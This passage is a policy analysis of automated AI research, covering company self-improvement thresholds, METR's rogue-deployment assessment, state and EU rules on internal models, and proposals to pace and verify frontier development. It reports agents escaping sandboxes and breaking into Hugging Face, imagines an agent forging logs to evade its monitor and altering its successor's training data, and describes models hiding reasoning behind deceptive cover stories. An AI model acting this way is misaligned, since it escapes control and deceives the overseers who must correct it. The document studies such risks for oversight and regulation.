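Doubling the pace of progress also requires more than doubling researchers' productivity. By the formula Kwa cites, even researchers who produced 2.8 times as much would fall short of Anthropic's threshold.

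OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models. In the framework's example, a step of that size takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If each such step added 10 points to scores on a fixed set of tests, a 30-point gain would take 60 weeks at the 2024 pace and 12 weeks at five times that pace.

To detect this, OpenAI would need the dates since 2024 on which its internal models reached each score on the same tests. It would also need records of how much computing power each model took to train, and logs showing whether people or agents designed and ran the experiments. Otherwise, it could not tell whether a burst of progress came from automated research or from a new data centre.

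If "several months" means three, OpenAI could confirm the speed-up only after about 12 weeks, when it would already have made more than a year's progress at the 2024 pace. Under the timing condition, those 12 weeks count as detection time, before anyone has decided what to do. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this criticism and prefers Anthropic's lower threshold. OpenAI's other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give earlier warning, but the post objects that the framework doesn't explain how this differs from the superhuman performance that models already show on narrow tasks.

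But a lower threshold is harder to distinguish from noise. On the ninefold baseline, METR's October estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic means growth of about 65 times a year, but anything from 27 to 470 times would fit the evidence. AI was also already helping during METR's earlier comparison period, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires a baseline without significant AI help.

### Baselines that fade and wording that moves

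Comparisons with the past get harder every year. Nobody can rerun 2024 to check how fast research went without today's agents, and researchers who joined later have no 2024 baseline of their own. Tests also stop showing whether progress is speeding up once models score near the maximum. OpenAI has replaced one of its older self-improvement tests because models were approaching that limit, and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable.

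Anthropic has changed its research threshold repeatedly:

- In October 2024, it added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development.
- In March 2025, it split this into two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress.
- On 24 February 2026, two weeks after it found entry-level automation hard to rule out, it published a new policy without that level.
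- In April, it specified that "double the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity.
- In July, it ruled that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI.

The July change matters most for oversight. Suppose chip shortages would have cut the pace of progress to 0.4 of normal, but AI tools restore it to normal. AI would then be making research 2.5 times as fast and accounting for more than half of all progress, yet the company would be no closer to the threshold.

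Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace under these conditions may well continue instead of accelerating. This is a fair way to define a runaway process but a poor guide to how much checking the research needs, because people have to oversee the agents' work however fast the field is moving.

The old level required a written case that the model would not carry out dangerous sabotage. The timing of Anthropic's February change looks bad, but the new policy moves this safeguard to a separate threshold rather than simply dropping it. That threshold covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access, and the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument on the same point. Anthropic also calls the policy a living document, publishes every version with its reasons, and concedes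 that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It says earlier, more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but it has not yet set any.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. OpenAI said the tighter standards responded to growing capability in general, not only to the break-in. New evidence is a good reason to rewrite a rule, but if a company can redefine a threshold whenever a model approaches it, the main constraint on the company is the public embarrassment of doing so.

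### Companies as their own examiners

Each company also decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold. According to the critical post on OpenAI's threshold, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside group had tested. Astra's system card describes outside tests for biology and cyberattacks, but none in its section on self-improvement. The post recommends that independent bodies make these decisions, because an AI company's income depends on continuing development.

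OpenAI has said it intends to involve outside organisations as it develops its new approach. Anthropic's written policy goes further. At least 200 employees must see the full text of each risk report, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of any risk report.

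Without such a request, Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. The requirement for outside review can therefore depend on whether Anthropic estimates the speed-up at 1.9 or 2.

Self-assessment can still reveal faults. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some others without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. To avoid rushed work, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, which may have improved the tests but also made the rule easier to follow.

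### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, describes a broader outside assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR assessed the companies as a whole instead of waiting for a particular model's release, so it could cover internal use, which tests before release can miss.

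METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what they were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that agents in use in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

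The Hugging Face break-in two months later was consistent with this, although those agents were arguably not fully a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started them.

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements for some of METR's evaluations. However, any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information, and each could remove that information from the report. METR mentioned these removals only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry than about any one company, and METR says the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly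 to account.

METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to give the public evidence on three questions: what internal incidents reveal about the alignment of a company's models, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up progress.

### An internal audit that reports to the board

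Outside assessors depend on a company's invitation and eventually leave. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes permanent internal auditors, which banks and listed companies already have. They work for the company but report directly to its board, and they don't run the activities they check. They would give the board information that doesn't come through the executives whose decisions it is judging. At Anthropic, for instance, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy approve each risk report and then inform the board. The board has to approve a report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers' systems already pose.

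Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which auditors could work:

| Level | What auditors would check | How soon the findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and safeguards block harmful output | Quickly | High |
| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in practice | More slowly | Medium |
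| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and whether warnings reach them | Slowest | Low |

How often to audit depends on the level being audited. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three would be released between yearly model audits. Decision-making structures change less often and need less frequent review. Constant audits would keep the findings current but take up the time of the safety teams they are supposed to help.

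Deciding how much access to give auditors is a harder problem. Auditors who see code, logs and test results can reach better conclusions than those who read only policies, but each extra person with access adds a risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting different levels of access, limiting its duration, or using a secure room for the most sensitive material. They favour a mixed team in which a chief audit executive inside the company works with outside specialists. The executive can see secrets that an outside firm could not, and the specialists bring technical skill and some independence.

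Their paper compares design options and does not report a trial at an AI company. Auditors employed by the company may hesitate to contradict a powerful founder, and a board can ignore what they find. But many of the checks at the system and governance levels require neither new science nor agreement about how fast research was moving in 2024. The June warning about OpenAI's message board did not get past the on-call staff. Auditors could test for this kind of failure by setting off a realistic alarm without telling the staff on call, and timing how long the warning takes to reach someone who can stop the work.

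## Laws on AI used inside the company that built it

Most product safety rules apply once a company starts to sell something. That is too late for automated AI research, which happens before any release and may use a model the company never releases. Company safety frameworks cover some of the period before release, and the first American law to address it took effect in 2026.

An internal model can be riskier than the same model sold to customers, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Companies often give staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to change the company's code and launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. Once a model is public, users, researchers and journalists may notice its faults, but they know only what the company tells them about an internal model.

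### Models that may never go on sale

In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains.

Companies may increasingly keep AI models for internal use only. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones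 at all.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed the start of one model's training to improve security.

The article's sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how widely employees share these fears. But as Anthropic's reply points out, a company that keeps a dangerous model in-house could still have it do research every day, while avoiding the legal duties that begin at release.

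### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Most duties apply to "large" developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

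The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a safety report on a model that it keeps to itself. Three other duties do cover internal use:

- A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and how it reviews those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company.
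- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

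A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

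1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

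The first three kinds require physical injury or enormous damage, so the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could probably have counted only as the fourth.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

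SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. This may be its most useful provision for internal models, because employees are the most likely to know that a summary is misleading. The late amendments removed contractors from this protection.

The law lets companies rewrite their frameworks, but a large developer must now publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

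### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained at the time that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed a rewritten version, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

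The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions and most of its duties, including the quarterly summaries. It applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The main differences are:

- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same.
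- Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any alternative to the quarterly schedule.
- A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement identifying itself and its main owners. It must renew the statement every two years.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

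The office can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Unlike SB 53, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It requires companies' frameworks to describe how they govern internal use of their AI, MeriTalk reports. Illinois is also the first state to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

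### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations is one of these. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies that sign it a way to comply.

Whether the rules cover a purely internal model depends on how one reads the act. It applies to an AI *system* once a company puts it into service, including for the company's "own use". For the *model* inside the system, the act mentions only placing the model on the market. But an explanatory passage says that when a company builds its own model into a system and puts it into service, the model should count as being on the market.

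An agent with tools and access to company servers is such a system. Kwon and Casper therefore conclude that the act would cover most internal models that do real work in the EU. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that this exemption does not cover developing commercial models. They also note that key boundaries of the act remain untested.

Under the Code, companies must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and update their reports when its capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains new tools. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, even if they never release the model. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

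As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act allows the European Commission, from August 2026, to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### Federal law

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53, under its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

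In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would suspend such state laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override these laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

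For automated research, it matters a lot whether such a power covers models that companies never release. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would let the Department of Energy request developers' code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the company's custody, so a company that refused to cooperate could keep using the model internally.

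### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined the EU rules, the two state laws and the Senate bill in January 2026 and found three gaps.

California and New York both require companies to describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, which leaves their scope unclear. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A model can also change gradually from an experiment to a tool that everyone depends on, so there may be no clear date when the review is due.

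The second is that the laws require checks at intervals, while internal models change continuously. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to other agents. By March it may be far more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report.

The third gap is that regulators have little information about internal models. They can't ask about a model unless they know it exists, and from New York's required filings they learn which companies to watch, but not which models those companies run. The quarterly summaries don't include the underlying test results, and neither state has an independent way to verify the summaries. In the EU, the detailed report on a model is due only when the company places the model on the market, so for internal models regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's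 procedures.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on, or on its access to sensitive systems. This would suit automated research, but regulators would depend on companies to describe the work honestly. A threshold for the computing power a model uses while running would be easier to verify, but might miss a dangerous model that uses little. From 2028, the Illinois audits could give regulators more independent information, if auditors can see internal models as well as the paperwork.

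### An invented escape

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also seen agents escape from sandboxes in internal tests. Suppose something similar happens at a large Californian developer with offices in New York and Paris. The company uses an unreleased frontier model in all three places to design and run its successor's training. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers discover that an agent has left its sandbox and altered the successor's training data on another server, though nobody is hurt.

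In one version of the story, the agent used a network connection that somebody had left open, and it hid nothing. In the other, it forged log entries so that the monitor would not notice.

| | California | New York | EU, for a company that has signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the escape | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal use; send quarterly summaries | The same, and file a statement before operating the model in the state | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life |
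| Open connection, no deception | No incident report | No incident report | Report by 6 March if this is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Forged log entries | Report by 16 March if they show materially increased catastrophic risk | Report by 9 a.m. on 4 March on the same condition, if the engineers recognise it at once | Report by 6 March if this is a serious cybersecurity breach |

In the first version, an AI system has tampered with the training of its successor, and the company does not have to send an incident report to either state. The escape might appear in the next quarterly summary if the company includes it in a risk assessment. An employee in California who works on these risks could also report it to the attorney general if they reasonably believe it reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public.

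In the second version, the company itself first judges whether the forgery shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A cautious company would report it, but another might call it a harmless glitch.

Even after a report, neither state law requires the company to stop the agents, discard the altered successor or tell the public. If the company promised to do these things in its framework, breaking the promise is a violation, but this gives companies a reason to promise little. The reporting deadlines are also too long for the authorities to help stop a fast attack like the one on Hugging Face, where agents had access to the company's systems for only about two days. The reports are more useful for investigating an escape and preventing another.

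### Apollo's framework

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, proposed a stricter arrangement before these laws existed. Its paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes two dangers. A scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use its role in a company's AI research to gain resources and influence. A company could also speed up its research in secret until it had enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

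Their framework has five parts:

1. The company tests a model for scheming, and for whether its safeguards could contain a scheming model, before anyone uses it internally.
2. Written rules decide which people may use the model and for what, with different levels of access.
3. A dedicated team and an oversight board supervise internal use through technical monitoring and human review.
4. Before internal use begins, the company describes the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards in a document for selected staff and government agencies.
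5. The company and the government prepare emergency plans in case these measures fail.

Each layer is meant to catch some of what the others miss. In the invented case, the access rules might have stopped the research agents from reaching the training data, and the government would have known about the model before it escaped. The first layer may be the weakest, because a deceptive model might pass a test for scheming. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

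Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies and suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for information. Companies could adopt the first three parts on their own, but the last two require a government agency with the staff and secure facilities to handle the information.

### Pathogens, chemicals and pesticides

Stix and colleagues reviewed seven other fields, including nuclear research, experimental aircraft and new drugs, to show that governments can regulate a product before its sale. They concentrated on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, because these are most like AI in how fast, how far and how irreversibly harm can spread. In all of them they found rules on assessing risk, sharing safety information and limiting who may use the material inside the organisation.

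In the United States, for example, a laboratory must register before holding the most dangerous pathogens, and staff who handle them must pass a security check. A manufacturer must usually notify the government 90 days before making a new chemical, and larger field trials of an unregistered pesticide require a permit.

The comparison works well on the central point. A virus or an AI agent can escape from a laboratory that has no customers, so a rule that applies only once a product is sold would not cover this danger. The comparison also shows that regulators can handle commercial secrets, since chemical companies have to reveal what they plan to make.

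The comparison with pathogens and toxic chemicals works less well for testing. A pathogen on an official list is a known organism, and scientists can measure how poisonous a chemical is at a given dose. There is no comparable measure of how likely a model is to escape. A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, and its developers may change it every day. Copies of a model are harder for an inspector to track than vials in a freezer, because a file of model weights looks like any other large file.

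These differences weaken the case for a licence that certifies an internal model as safe, because nobody knows how to establish that. They are a weaker objection to registration, access limits and early notice, which don't depend on measuring a model's safety.

### The case against early rules

Critics of early regulation can object that it puts trade secrets at risk. A detailed report on an internal model may reveal how a company trains it, and a leak would help competitors or hostile governments. Kwon and Casper take this concern seriously but note that the banking, nuclear power and pharmaceutical industries have found ways to give regulators confidential information. SB 53 makes the reports on internal use confidential and lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, so the public can't check whether the regulator is doing its job.

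Complying with rules also takes money and time. If a law treats every experiment as a deployment, researchers may have to write an assessment before trying a harmless idea, which would slow all research, including safety research. The existing laws limit this burden by putting most duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, for which a quarterly summary is a small expense. Continuous inspection would cost much more and require experts whom governments may struggle to hire.

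The most persuasive objection to legislating early is that the law may lock in a bad standard. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so lawmakers should start by requiring transparency. New York had to rewrite its law before it took effect, and Anthropic has repeatedly revised its own research threshold. A law that had copied an early version of that threshold would now require companies to apply a test that Anthropic has abandoned.

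Even the simple threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations will become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's worked example, a developer could match a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today with about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year, and would fall outside the law. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, and recommend changes to the legislature. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, under which the company in the invented case does not have to report the first escape.

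## Proposals to control the pace of automated AI research

California and New York require AI companies to describe and report the risks of their internal models, but neither state's law provides a way to slow automated AI research. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help create one. Since then, a think tank has worked out what the government could do first, and OpenAI has proposed a measure that companies could use to decide when to stop.

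### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its one request, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is that the US government support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day and 1,324 later. All the first-day signers worked at companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nearly a quarter of them, 267, are anonymous on the copy of that day's list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter's signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Ilya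 Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signers want the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one ever becomes necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not specify which research a slowdown would cover or what would trigger it.

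Chief executives who want to slow down could in principle just do so. The signers' answer is that a company that slows down alone gets overtaken, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and the outcomes are worth the following invented numbers of points:

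| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

An agreement to slow down helps only if cheating doesn't pay. If a company that gets caught cheating loses 5 points, and the chance of catching it is *q*, then a company that cheats while the other keeps its word can expect

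$$4 - 5q$$

points. This is less than 3 if *q* is more than one in five. Checks on such an agreement could therefore miss most violations and still work, as long as somebody can impose the penalty. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* likewise concludes that any slowdown would have to be collective, and that companies and countries would need a way to verify that the others were sticking to it.

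Many leading researchers were worried about automated research well before the letter. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 prominent researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how soon it would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. They were also split on whether governments should set red lines (capabilities or activities that are off limits to developers), though almost all favoured more transparency. The interviewers picked people for their standing in the field, so the result doesn't show what share of all AI researchers would agree.

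Several bills in Congress would provide some of this transparency. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the same month as the letter. The act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. These bills would inform the government but give it no way to set the pace of that research. The draft that Senate negotiators had by September comes closer, because it would let the government block unsafe models.

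### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

Fist and colleagues published their report nine days after the letter. They found some empirical support for the signers' claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, but thought the claims about the risks, and about pacing as the answer to them, relied more on qualitative arguments. The evidence on speed was mixed even then, with Anthropic's own benchmarks showing its progress accelerating and Epoch AI's independent ones showing no recent change.

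They also found the word "pacing" vague and proposed a definition. The government would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a limit for each. A company that passed a limit would have incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, either bringing existing AI to more users or making further automation safer. Under this arrangement, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

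Most of the 23 recommendations prepare for that decision. Many of them involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI.

| Area | Number | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish data on how much of their research AI does; Congress requires disclosure of risk management and incidents, and protects whistleblowers |
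| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, clearer roles for agencies, better intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for a period of very rapid progress |
| Verification | 6 | A public-private consortium, test hardware, prizes, a verifiable data centre, research programmes, monitoring by intelligence agencies |
| Resilience | 2 | Better defences against cyberattacks and biological threats |
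| The US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection of model weights, more electricity and data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China, shared work among national AI institutes |

Fist and colleagues chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turns out to be harmless. Better defences against hackers, for example, are worth having in any case. This makes the list easier to defend than a slowdown would be, but a government could carry out all 23 measures without deciding when to slow research down.

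**Guidelines for rapid progress.** Recommendation 6 comes closest to that decision. CAISI would draw up guidelines with AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators before anyone needs them. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, specify the human oversight that automated research requires, and explain how to divide resources between making models more capable and making them safer. They would also include plans for moving researchers and computing power without bankrupting the companies.

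A threshold could depend on how fast models improve, or on damage, such as a series of incidents with misaligned models that together cause more than a set amount of harm. Thresholds based on damage are easier to measure, but they trigger a response only after the harm has occurred. Fist and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not propose any particular threshold. They also do not ask companies or the government to commit to following the guidelines, and say the main value lies in the planning itself.

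**A contest to break verification.** An agreement between rivals needs some way to see what each of them does with its chips. There are four main ideas for this:

- Meters record how much power a data centre draws. Training a model tends to use more power, with large synchronised peaks, while running a finished model uses less and varies less.
- AI chips securely report facts about the code they are running.
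- Checkers re-run a small share of a company's computations to see whether the results match what the company declared.
- An AI inspector reads confidential records, answers only whether the company kept the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

Suppose a company carries out ten forbidden runs and the checkers re-run a random 5% of its work. The chance that they pick at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, twice the detection rate needed to deter cheating in the earlier example. But this method can only catch runs on computers the checkers know about. Under Recommendation 12, intelligence agencies would therefore look for undeclared data centres, using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales.

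None of these technologies is mature. By optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on them. Recommendation 9 would attract more by offering prizes, including a large competition that could run as follows:

1. Companies and governments describe the kinds of agreement they might want.
2. Teams propose verification systems, and judges select the best.
3. Each team gets a small cluster of real AI hardware, using less than a megawatt of power.
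4. The teams sign mock agreements, for example to run finished models but not to train new ones.
5. Teams win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team broke one.

The last step makes the competition worthwhile, because the parties learn little from a verification system that nobody has tried to cheat. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that no mock contest would face attacks as strong as those of a national intelligence service. They also think that some promises may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as a promise to use reinforcement learning only to make models better aligned. The checkers would have to establish the purpose of the training as well as its type.

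Recommendation 16 proposes tighter chip controls to gain time. The United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in access to it. In August 2026, Chinese companies could still get computing power by buying some powerful American chips legally, smuggling others, ordering chips from foreign factories through front companies, and renting the best chips through cloud services abroad. The report asks the government to close these routes and urges Congress to pass two bills, one to write the limits on chip exports into law and one to require chips to verify their location.

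Fist and colleagues estimate that the American lead over China is about eight months. They think chip controls, together with measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American models, could extend it to more than two years in the best case. One of those estimates comes from the US industry, which would benefit from the policy. The recommendations are also in some tension, because a government would be restricting China's access to chips while asking China to agree on common guidelines. Fist and colleagues see the lead as leverage in such talks, but it might equally convince China that pacing is a way to keep China behind.

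### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed two principles that companies might agree on in *People must remain in control of the future*. One is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The other is that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each successive threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

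Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. They said that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

For the thresholds, they favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that companies compare their models by this measure. Companies take the measurement after pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to carry out tasks.

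To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>,

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss. Suppose two models predict the same three tokens of computer code:

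| | First token | Second token | Third token | Product | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.71 | 1.00 |
| Stronger model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.77 |

A perplexity of 2.15 means that the stronger model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

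The invented losses are close to real ones. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 and began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. OpenAI measures the loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The advance from an early chatbot to a model that does original mathematics therefore corresponds to a drop of about 0.23, so companies would have to set their limits to within a few hundredths.

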